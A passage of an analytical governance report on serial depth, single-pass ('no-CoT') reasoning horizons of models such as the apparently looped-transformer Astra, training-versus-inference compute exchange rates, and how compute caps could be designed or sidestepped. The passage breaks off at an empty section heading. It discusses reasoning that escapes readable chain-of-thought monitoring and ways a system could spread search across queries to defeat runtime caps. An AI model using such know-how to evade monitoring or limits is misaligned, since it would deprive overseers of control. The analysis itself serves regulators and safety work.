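In Sheffield and colleagues' version of the measure, an output counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, such as text or code. Developers must not later add new kinds of output or use the tokens to encode some other type of data. Ordinary post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, does not change the measure. That includes distillation and reinforcement learning, even if they make the model's written reasoning harder to follow. The researchers accept this drawback because nobody can know before training how readable the reasoning will be.

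The rule also means the measure doesn't count work moved into the weights. Sheffield and colleagues discuss the method that taught GPT-2 Small to multiply without written steps, and conclude that it adds no depth. This is correct by their definition, since the network had the same layers before and after. The training changed only how much of the task the network could do in one pass.

They also warn that, through distillation, a shallow model might learn from a deeper one some skills that require long chains of reasoning and that it could not have worked out itself. They therefore want companies to disclose any use of high-depth models as teachers. The chess network in the previous section learned in much the same way, from a program that searches.

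Distillation can't teach a shallow student a function that no circuit of the permitted size and depth computes. But many functions may have shallow circuits that ordinary training would never find, and a deeper teacher can help a student find them. If widely held conjectures are true, some planning problems have no shallow circuits, whatever constants the circuits contain, so precomputation would not be enough to solve them. This is a stronger guarantee than a cap on steps gives. However, the theory describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, and nobody has proved that any practical task is impossible at a depth of 4,490.

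### Within a factor of two of GPT-4

Depth became a public issue in early September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used recurrent depth, a design also called a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, explains that such a model sends its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Sixty layers used twice are about as deep as 120 used once. Sebastian Raschka points out that the repeated passes add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do.

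On 2 September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the "computation graph" of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". TNW (2026) gives the date of the reply, and *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) reproduces the text. Sheffield and colleagues quote it as an example of the industry already using the idea of serial depth informally.

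The statement gives no figure for GPT-4 and no rule for counting, so outsiders can't turn it into a number, but they can compare it with the usual growth in depth. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If the number of active parameters grows with the square root of training compute, and training compute grows fivefold a year, depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8), or 1.22, each year. At that rate, depth would have doubled in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra.

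A doubling of depth over the whole period is therefore unremarkable, but the increase may have come all at once. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or even somewhat shallower. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

A higher count doesn't always mean more capacity to reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, runs two normalization routines in each of its 61 layers, and each routine adds 100 to the depth. These 12,200 operations work on only 16 numbers at a time and involve no learned weights, so they can't do any planning. Sheffield and colleagues regard the model's high score as a flaw in their measure.

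### How long a task fits into one pass

Researchers can also directly measure what models do without written reasoning. They make a model answer immediately, then compare how often it succeeds with how long each question would take a person. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% success rate.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) applied this measure to fairly easy competition problems, which models had to answer without a chain of thought (CoT). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had been doubling every nine months. One problem of about this length is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The answer is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105, which Opus 4.5 gave without writing out any steps.

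Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, and there is always a risk that a model has memorized the answers. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) …* (2025), Greenblatt reports that Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80 to 90% of problems from well-known contests and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones, which suggested that it remembered them. Greenblatt therefore collected 907 problems from less familiar sources, and success on these fell as difficulty rose.

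In June 2026 Gould, Ward and colleagues published a much broader test, *Think Fast*, with more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. Most of the tests require a one-token answer, so the model has to finish in one pass. The fitted curve corrects for lucky guesses and allows for uncertainty about the human times. The horizon has doubled about once a year. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 it was 3.0 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

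*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports Astra's results on 37 of these benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten, while GPT-5.5 did so on four, and the remaining tests contain too few long tasks to show where Astra starts to fail. A direct fit gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, with almost no upper limit on the estimate. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every question. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

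A reader objected that the invented failures largely determine the upper end of this range, and that Astra might well solve half of some new set of two-hour tasks. The reader would conclude only that the horizon is probably more than 8 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute separately estimated a horizon of about 30 minutes for mathematics alone. The institute had limited time for testing and warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

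One number also conceals very uneven abilities:

| Test, answered at once | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

Among the tests that still gave a usable estimate, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on a monitoring task. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the overall horizon from 19 minutes to about a minute and a half. A person may spend most of those 19 minutes recalling facts or doing arithmetic rather than planning, while a network can take facts straight from its weights and do many calculations in parallel.

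### Training or added layers

Most of the growth in the single-pass horizon before Astra probably came from training. Each year, depth in open models has risen by about 22%, while the horizon has doubled. Depth alone could explain this only if the horizon grew with roughly the 3.5th power of depth. That is possible, since one extra layer may make a new method feasible. But if OpenAI's models before Astra were no deeper than GPT-4, as Sheffield and colleagues suspect, they improved without added depth.

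The multiplication experiments isolate the effect better than any comparison of commercial models, because GPT-2 Small went from failure to near-perfect accuracy with the same number of layers.

A model can also do more in a single pass by working in parallel. Greenblatt put meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer, and Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem had the same effect. The gain was equivalent to about a 1.3-fold increase in the time horizon. For Astra, 500 counting tokens raised the score on competition mathematics from 77% to 89%. The extra tokens give the network more positions to compute in parallel, but barely lengthen the longest chain of sequential steps. A limit on depth would not prevent these gains, and neither would a limit on the tokens a model writes, because the filler is part of the input.

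Astra's gain is harder to explain, because its designers changed the depth and the training at the same time. At one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to 19 should take more than two and a half years, but OpenAI did it within months. Pachocki attributes the gain in unwritten reasoning to better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that greater general ability explains all of it, since the result is so far above the earlier trend. Added depth could explain the perfect score on chains of up to ten lookups, because each lookup needs the result of the last. But GPT-5.5 already scored 63%, and training could have taught Astra to use its existing layers better. Testing a version of Astra trained in the same way without the loops would help settle the question, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

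Suppose a regulator in 2023 had capped depth at twice GPT-4's. By Pachocki's account, all of OpenAI's current frontier models would comply. If the horizon doubled every year up to GPT-5.5, GPT-4 could handle tasks of about 20 seconds in a single pass. Astra can probably handle tasks of 15 to 40 minutes under the same cap.

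## How much inference compute a unit of training compute replaces

In the multiplication experiments, training replaced up to 246 tokens of written working. To find a more general exchange rate between training and inference compute, researchers compare combinations of the two that give the same test score.

### Curves of equal performance

A graph can show the trade-off between training compute, on the horizontal axis, and inference compute per question, on the vertical axis. Each step along either axis multiplies the amount by ten. A line through every combination that reaches a given score, such as 70% on some test, slopes down to the right, because a model with more training needs less inference to reach that score.

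The slope of the curve gives the exchange rate between training compute and inference compute. If a model with ten times the training compute needs a tenth of the inference compute, the curve drops one step for each step to the right, and the rate is 1. If it needs only a hundredth, the rate is 2. At a rate of r, multiplying training compute by m divides the inference compute needed by mʳ.

The curve looks like an L. Its left end is nearly vertical because a model with too little training never reaches 70%, however long it runs. Its right end is nearly flat because the model already answers about as briefly as it can, so more training saves almost no inference compute. Training and inference compute can be traded for each other only between these ends, over a range that Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* describes as often a few orders of magnitude.

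These rates compare multiples of compute rather than absolute amounts. Suppose the original training run took 10²⁴ FLOP, and ten times more training cuts the inference for each answer from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁴ FLOP. The extra training takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and saves 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer, so the savings equal the extra training compute after ten billion answers.

The slope, r, also determines how to serve a given number of users with the least total compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes a developer who spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If r is 1, training ten times longer raises training compute to 10 units and cuts inference compute to 10, so the total falls from 101 units to 20. Total compute is lowest when training gets a share r/(r + 1) of it, which is half if r is 1 and two thirds if r is 2. Developers with many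 users therefore have a reason to move work into training even if nobody caps running time.

### Early estimates

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks by self-play, using AlphaZero's method, and varied how many positions they examined before each move, from 1 to 512. On a 9-by-9 board, ten times as much training compute reduced the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15 (10^1.18). For a network of fixed size, about 34 times as much training would reduce the search from 64 positions to one, the minimum, after which more training could not replace any more search.

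Jones had thought of compute during play as much "cheaper" than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones suggests this is possible because a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

Two years later, *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) compared several techniques. The table converts its estimates of the largest possible trade into multiples.

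| Technique | Training compute changes by up to | Inference compute changes by up to | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16× | 5× | 0.6 |
| Tree search in games | 40× | 40× | 1 |
| Pruning (removing weights) | 10× | 10× | 1 |
| Many attempts, answers expensive to check | 10× | 28× | 1.45 |
| Many attempts, answers cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 2 |

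The last technique has by far the widest range. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The extra attempts help only if someone can identify the correct one, which is easy for a program that comes with automatic tests and hard for most other work. The range for tree search shrinks to zero as a player approaches perfect play.

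As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of either kind of compute by using somewhat more than one extra order of magnitude of the other. Combining techniques could extend the range to two or three orders of magnitude. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, summarizes this work and Jones's by equating ten times more inference with three to ten times more pre-training, a rate of one to two orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of pre-training. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimated that saving a factor of 100 in training usually takes 100 to 1,000 times more inference. For mathematics and coding, they estimated that 100,000 to a million times more inference could save a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in training.

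Most of these estimates predate reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Ord later used a chart OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, to estimate a separate rate for this training. On competition mathematics, a hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, a rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training.

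Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the data behind this estimate as thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts. It also points to newer training algorithms whose results improve much faster with compute. It agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make productive use of longer outputs. To the extent that this is true, a token cap would remove some of the benefit of this training.

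### Measuring the rate on language models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026), written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a much broader analysis of current models. It combines test results and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main comparisons use four tests, on science, competition mathematics, very hard expert questions and reasoning about long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into bands by training compute and token count, then averaged the ten best scores in each combination of bands.

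The headline rate comes from a single score, 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached that score with 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP used 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude. At 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, the models with less training would have used 2.8 million tokens.

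The corrected rate is almost the same as Jones's rate for Hex, but it is much less precise than the agreement suggests. Each training band covers a factor of about 3.2, so models in the two bands could differ in training compute by as little as 3.2 times or as much as 32 times. The true rate could therefore be from 0.8 to 2.3. Most of the training figures for closed models are estimates, because developers have disclosed few of them. Models with more training compute also tend to be newer, so some of their advantage may come from better methods.

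Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, because larger models use more compute per token. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers get the best language model from a given amount of training compute by increasing its size and its training text in proportion, which is known as the Chinchilla rule. Under this rule, ten times the training compute produces a model about 3.2 times as large, which uses about 3.2 times as much compute per token. If the models in the two bands differed in this way, using 14.4 times fewer tokens would reduce FLOP by only a factor of 4.5, for a rate of about 0.66. Developers now make their models smaller than the rule recommends, so the real correction is probably less severe.

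Many more comparisons support the finding that models with more training score higher at any given token budget. In every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores level off as models use more tokens, and the run with the most tokens often doesn't score best. Newer models can usually use more tokens before their scores level off, but the score gained from each tenfold increase in tokens shows no consistent trend over time.

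OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, so comparing them avoids the problem of different release dates. It trained the larger model with about nine times as much compute. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. These ratios are rough because each gain was calculated from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort.

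The larger model's advantage per token was generally greater on harder tests. These results suggest that inference is a worse substitute for training on hard, long tasks, whereas Ruiloba Portilla concludes that it substitutes most effectively there. If a model with less training gains little from extra tokens on those tasks, more inference can't replace much training.

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, reach a similar conclusion from a solvable mathematical model. A predictor draws k answers, and a judge scores them and picks one, favouring high scores. With an accurate judge, more samples always reduce the error, and with a perfect judge that always picks the highest-scoring answer, the error falls in proportion to 1/k². If the judge is inaccurate enough, there is a best value of k, beyond which more samples increase the error because they include more wrong answers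 that the judge scores highly. They found similar best values of k with small language models on school mathematics problems. In their theory, the advantage of extra inference over extra training data also shrinks as the task gets harder.

### Training past the compute-optimal point

The Chinchilla rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. This minimizes training compute for a given level of quality, but it doesn't account for how many people will use the model. Most developers now use far more tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens, about 14 times the recommended amount, and Google trained Gemma 7B on 6 trillion, about 43 times. Lee and colleagues give the extreme example of Qwen2-0.5B, whose developers used about 1,200 times the recommended amount.

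Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of use. A model with N parameters takes about 6N FLOP for each training token and 2N for each token it reads or writes afterwards. If it trains on D tokens and processes I tokens over its lifetime, the total is

6ND + 2NI.

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" calculates the model size and number of training tokens that minimize the sum of training and inference compute for a given model quality. Suppose a developer wants a model as good as a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens. Choosing a 7-billion-parameter model instead reduces inference compute from 5.2 × 10²² to 2.8 × 10²² FLOP. Training the smaller model to the same quality takes about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP more, so the developer saves 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of total compute.

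For a 30-billion-parameter model that will process 10 trillion tokens, the replacement that needs the least total compute has 13.6 billion parameters and trains on 2.84 times as much text. It uses 29% more training compute and 55% less inference compute, a rate of about 3. The average over the whole range of this technique is only 0.6 (see the table above), so the first step past the compute-optimal point saves much more inference compute, relative to the training compute it adds, than later steps do. Ten trillion tokens is also a modest amount of use. Lee and colleagues cite OpenAI figures of more than 20 trillion tokens a day through its API alone in March 2026.

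Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters to check whether small models keep improving with so much data. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others were still improving at the highest ratios tested. But the gains were smaller than formulas fitted to ordinary training runs predict. The supply of useful text also limits how far developers can take this approach.

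Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that the case for small models becomes stronger if each question gets several attempts, because a model half the size can make twice as many attempts for the same inference compute. In one test, models had to predict the last word of a passage, with equal training and inference budgets. A 37-million-parameter model trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter could make 27 attempts, and at least one was right for 49.9% of the passages. The best model trained by the Chinchilla rule had 455 million parameters, could make only about two attempts, and succeeded on 27.3%.

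The result held on all eight tasks, and it also held after further training on example questions for three of them. But every model had fewer than a billion parameters, and the scoring assumes that someone can recognize the right answer among the attempts. Ruiloba Portilla finds the same shift towards small models in commercial practice, where models shrink by about 42% a year relative to the size the Chinchilla rule recommends.

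### The falling price of a fixed score

Prices reflect these choices and many others. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price per token at the time. Among the best-value models, the price of a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year from April 2024 to November 2025.

To separate the causes, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition leaves sellers of these models little room for profit, so their prices should follow costs closely. Prices fell faster among all models than among open-weight ones, and the difference gives an estimate of the effect of competition. After they removed the fall in hardware costs, about 30% a year, what remained was the effect of improvements in the models and in the software that runs them.

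| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Competition between sellers | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Better models and software | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The last row is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8 for science. It also depends on using only the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the adjusted price of a given science score didn't fall. Hardware assumptions matter less. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, and using that figure would change the 3.2 only to 3.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the 3.2 estimate and notes that it is close to the yearly gain in pretraining efficiency.

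This threefold fall reflects better training methods, distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and faster software for serving models. It also reflects developers spending more training compute on smaller models, which lowers the price of each answer without any new technique. Some of the apparent gain in efficiency is therefore work that developers have moved into the offline phase.

Epoch AI estimates a similar overall fall, very roughly a factor of five to ten a year. For example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took one OpenAI model 43 million tokens in April 2025 and a newer one 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by only a factor of three. Epoch AI thinks the decline could slow, because very small models may be unable to act as capable general agents however well developers train them. It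 also warns that distilled models tend to do better on standard tests than in other work.

Some published rates are far higher. Epoch AI's older analysis, *LLM inference price trends*, found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, but it used prices per token and ignored how many tokens a model needs. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running one collection of tests falls 73-fold a year. Other ways of averaging the same data give 27-fold or 32,000-fold, mainly because of one early, very expensive reasoning model. But the cost of running the best available model on a test has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues.

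### A hundredfold more training under the same cap

Suppose a runtime cap allows 10,000 tokens per answer, and a developer replaces a model with one that has had 100 times as much training compute. At the current growth rate of five times a year, as estimated by Epoch AI, this takes just under three years. The published rates give very different answers to how much more inference the old model would need to match the new one:

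| Source of the rate | Extra inference for 10× training | Extra inference for 100× training |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15× | 225× |
| Ruiloba Portilla, corrected | 14.4× | 207× |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as published | 25× | 630× |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 10–32× | 100–1,000× |
| Many attempts with cheap checking | 100× | 10,000× |

At the corrected rate, the old model would need about 2.1 million tokens per answer. The cap is still 10,000 tokens, but it now allows performance that previously required a cap 207 times higher.

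A cap that counts FLOP instead of tokens would work somewhat better. If the developer followed the Chinchilla rule, the new model would be ten times larger and could write only 1,000 tokens within the same limit. The old model would need 207,000 tokens to match the new model's performance, about 21 times its allowance. A developer who expected such a cap would have a strong reason to keep the model small and train it on more text.

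The calculation assumes that the same rate holds across the whole hundredfold increase. The old model might stop improving long before it reaches 2.1 million tokens. No amount of inference would then let it catch up, and the figure of 207 would understate what training has added. For short answers, the figure overstates it. If the old model needed only 100 tokens for a question, the formula gives about half a token for the new one, but a language model has to make at least one pass.

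All of these rates come from board games and standard tests, many of them in science and mathematics, where answers are easy to score. A unit of training compute may replace much less inference compute on unfamiliar kinds of input, such as the shuffled starting positions from which the small chess network played worse.

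## Whether a cap should cover training, inference or both

Training and inference can replace each other, so a cap on inference gives developers a reason to train for longer, and a cap on training gives them a reason to let the finished model run for longer. A cap could cover the steps taken on each query, those steps plus the amount of stored data, training compute alone, or all the computation behind an answer. Each of these guarantees something different, and a system can comply with any of them while defeating its purpose.

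### Steps per query

Under a cap of T steps, a system can spend at most T steps producing an answer after the question arrives. This limits search only if nothing the system has stored helps with the question. A tester can ensure this by choosing the question at random after the developer has fixed the weights. Suppose the tester picks a random function on 2⁴⁰ values, about a trillion, and asks which input gives a particular output. A system that can evaluate the function only a million times has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the input, however long it was trained.

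Few real questions are random. The chess network that learned from Stockfish runs one forward pass for each legal move, yet it plays blitz at grandmaster level.

A system can also defeat this cap without any training, by spreading one search over several queries. In a game with 30 legal moves at every turn, looking five moves ahead means examining 24.3 million positions. A system capped at one million positions per query can do this in 25 queries if it saves a short note after each one, recording the best results so far and where it stopped. AI agents already work in a similar way. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap*, a poster at a 2026 machine learning conference, that a single task can involve hundreds of calls to a model, each with its own long reasoning.

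An inference cap is most useful for limiting speed and scale. Limiting how much work a system can do per hour gives its supervisors more time to react, and limiting total inference restricts how many copies can run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. If the model needed 100 times as much inference to perform as well, the same chips could run only 1% as many copies. More training can lower the compute each copy needs, but each copy still needs at least one pass through the model per token.

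### Steps plus stored bits

Adding a limit of S bits on everything the system stores, including its weights, gives a guarantee that holds even if the developer knew the question in advance. With S set at 10 Gb, the figure Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggested, and running time T capped at a billion steps, a system can't hold a complete yes-or-no table for inputs longer than 33 bits. It also can't invert a typical random permutation of 80-bit strings. Yao's bound on function inversion requires S times T to be at least roughly the number of strings, about 10²⁴, and here it is only about 10¹⁹. Years of preparation would not help, because the system can't store enough of the results.

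But the chess network, a strong player trained on another program's searches, passes both tests. At 16 bits per weight, its 270 million parameters take up 4.3 Gb. An inspector who measured only its size and speed could not tell that labelling its training positions took 24 years of processor time. The search divided among 25 queries also passes, because its notes take up almost no space. Yet a limit of 10 Gb is too strict for general use, since it allows only 625 million 16-bit weights and would rule out nearly all current language models.

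The advantage of this combination is that an inspector can check it on the finished system without trusting the developer's account of how the system was made. Training compute is harder to verify this way because no general method can measure how much computation went into producing a file.

### Training compute only

A cap of C FLOP on training limits how much new work a developer can put into the weights. By Bennett's slow growth law, C steps of training on data that hold little stored work can't produce weights that would take far more than C steps to compute. The cap does not limit computation after training, so an agent trained just under the limit could run for a year, saving its results as it goes, and perform more operations than its training used.

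Focusing on training still makes sense for practical reasons. Developers train a model before anyone uses it, and training the largest models takes thousands of specialized chips. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law journal, says that developers can estimate training compute in advance and regulators can verify it afterwards. Because a large training run costs millions of dollars, a high limit affects only a few companies.

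A training cap also applies before a dangerous model exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a treaty built around such a cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means. The argument for capping only training therefore depends on imposing the cap before anyone trains such a model.

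The answer also depends on what counts as training. According to the law article, there is no agreed standard for this, and most estimates include only the final pre-training run, leaving out test runs and later fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular uses. Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training. A count limited to pre-training would miss about half of the combined total.

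### Can inference make up for less training?

In his February 2025 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord gave two arguments against relying on training limits. One is that inference can replace training. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times the normal amount of inference. Ord uses a rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of extra inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, so four are worth 2.8, or nearly three.

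A company couldn't afford to give every user 10,000 times the usual inference, but it could do so for a few important tasks. If a model answers only one question, it can write trillions of tokens before inference compute becomes comparable to training compute.

Ruiloba Portilla replies that models stop improving after a certain number of tokens, so inference alone probably couldn't raise a 10²⁴ model to the level of a 10²⁷ one. Ruiloba Portilla also cites a measured exchange rate as evidence against Ord, with 1.4 factors of ten in inference replacing one in training, but this rate agrees with Ord's. At 1.4, four factors of ten in inference would replace 2.9 in training, slightly more than Ord's rule gives. At the corrected rate of 1.16, they would replace 3.4.

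The reply therefore depends on the plateaus. They appear throughout Ruiloba Portilla's data, but the data come from single runs of increasing length. They don't cover repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and a checker picks the best, and which Ruiloba Portilla lists for further work. When answers are easy to check, repeated sampling can replace training with inference over by far the widest range. Ord's example is thus plausible for programming problems with automatic tests and much less so for work that is hard to check.

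Caparelli Piochi gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its R1 model with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the amount at which the European Union's stricter rules begin. R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 by reasoning at length. Better training methods may explain part of this result, so it doesn't show how much inference contributed.

Ord has since softened the claim. The 2025 essay had a section on "breaking" the strategy of governing AI through compute thresholds, while the revised report, published that October, says inference scaling will "complicate" it. Ord now argues that regulators need not abandon these thresholds, because extra inference also improves highly trained models, and these will probably remain the most capable.

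### When inference produces the training data

Ord's other argument is that a model can use inference to prepare the training of its successor. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built to play Go, learned this way:

1. Two copies of a network played 25,000 games against each other, using search to improve on the moves the network would have chosen by itself.
2. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured and the winner of each game.
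3. The improved network then guided the search in the next round of games.

After 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds, the program reached a rating of 5,185. The version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol was rated 3,739. Even without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Each round stored some of the search's benefit in the weights, and the next search started from those weights.

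Ord suggests that developers could let a language model reason at length, train it to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeat. The experiment that taught GPT-2 Small to multiply without written steps resembles one round of this process on one narrow task, but it doesn't show that a thousand rounds would keep producing gains. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no lab had visibly succeeded at this with language models, and he took that as a reason to be cautious about the idea.

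Ruiloba Portilla finds this argument harder to dismiss than the argument about replacing training. Developers are making models smaller and cheaper to run, which also makes it cheaper to generate training data. But companies would want cheap models for their customers anyway, so this trend is weak evidence that anyone is running such a loop.

The loop would defeat a training cap that counted only the operations used to update the weights, because such a cap would leave out the search used to produce the data. A cap that included data generation would count that search. Ord notes that the EU includes inference used in training, so the loop would count towards its threshold. He still worries about secrecy, because the EU's duties apply only to models that companies place on the European market. A company could run many rounds of the loop internally before outsiders learned how capable its models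 had become.

### Counting everything

The most comprehensive cap would cover training, data generation, teacher models, memory written between queries and total use. It would come closest to guaranteeing that an answer reflects little total computation. If examining a plan takes c steps and the total for an answer is at most C, at most C/c plans were examined in the counted history of that answer. Developers would also gain nothing by moving work from one phase to another.

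Such a cap needs careful accounting. For a single answer, the relevant total is

training + data generation + the teachers' own totals + earlier queries whose results the system uses + the current query.

A cap has to count a teacher model's full training compute toward every student model trained on its outputs, because any student may have learned the best strategy that the teacher's training found. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a teacher and then trains 1,000 smaller models on its outputs. Dividing the teacher's compute among them gives 10²³ FLOP per student, which is correct for accounting but can understate the compute behind what each student learned.

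A limit on total use could stop a model just because many people use it, which makes sense only if the aim is to limit scale. A model with 10 billion parameters that processes 20 trillion tokens a day uses about 4 × 10²³ FLOP daily and passes 10²⁵ FLOP in 25 days. If its conversations are independent, no single answer draws on more computation than before. That no longer holds if the model saves what it learns from one user and applies it for the next, because later answers then draw on the computation behind earlier ones.

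A single task still usually takes far less compute than training. *The Inference Gap* warns that the total inference by agents can greatly exceed a model's training compute, and this is true over many tasks. Suppose an agent makes 500 calls of 20,000 tokens each for one task, or 10 million tokens. Forethought's rough figure for a model like GPT-4 is 10 trillion training tokens, and each takes about three times as much compute as a token the model writes. The agent would have to complete about three million such tasks to use as much compute as its training did.

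### Work done by others

Even a total that includes all of this has to start counting at some point, and by then developers can already draw on a great deal of earlier work by other people and machines. The slow growth law doesn't rule out acquiring the results of long computations by copying them.

Human writing is the largest source. By the estimates of the brain's speed that Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite, a scientist's career of 80,000 working hours involves between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Training a model at the EU's threshold takes roughly 300 million times more computation than the lower figure, but less than the higher one. That range is too wide for any regulator to count a textbook toward the total. Records of physical experiments are even harder to count, because they can contain answers that no computer could feasibly calculate.

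A company that buys or downloads a model benefits from the compute used to train it, but may be unable to measure that compute because many developers don't publish the figure. Models also write some of the text on the public web. A company that trains on that text learns from other companies' models without choosing to, and has no practical way to trace them.

Published algorithms are the most compact source of precomputed knowledge. Someone who uses the matrix multiplication method that OpenAI published in October 2026 adds only a short program to their system, but benefits from the very large search that went into finding the method. Their system can therefore obey a very low cap.

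Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the training compute needed for a given level of capability threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would match one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer design alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Although they favour very strict compute limits, they conclude that these won't be enough unless governments also restrict AI research, and they propose a list of approved techniques for larger training runs.

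One can still defend a total cap because much of this inherited work is public. If every developer can use the same books and algorithms, the cap limits how far any one of them can get ahead of common knowledge. This defence fails for private purchases, such as access to a rival's unreleased model, unless the cap also counts the seller's computation.

### What actual rules count

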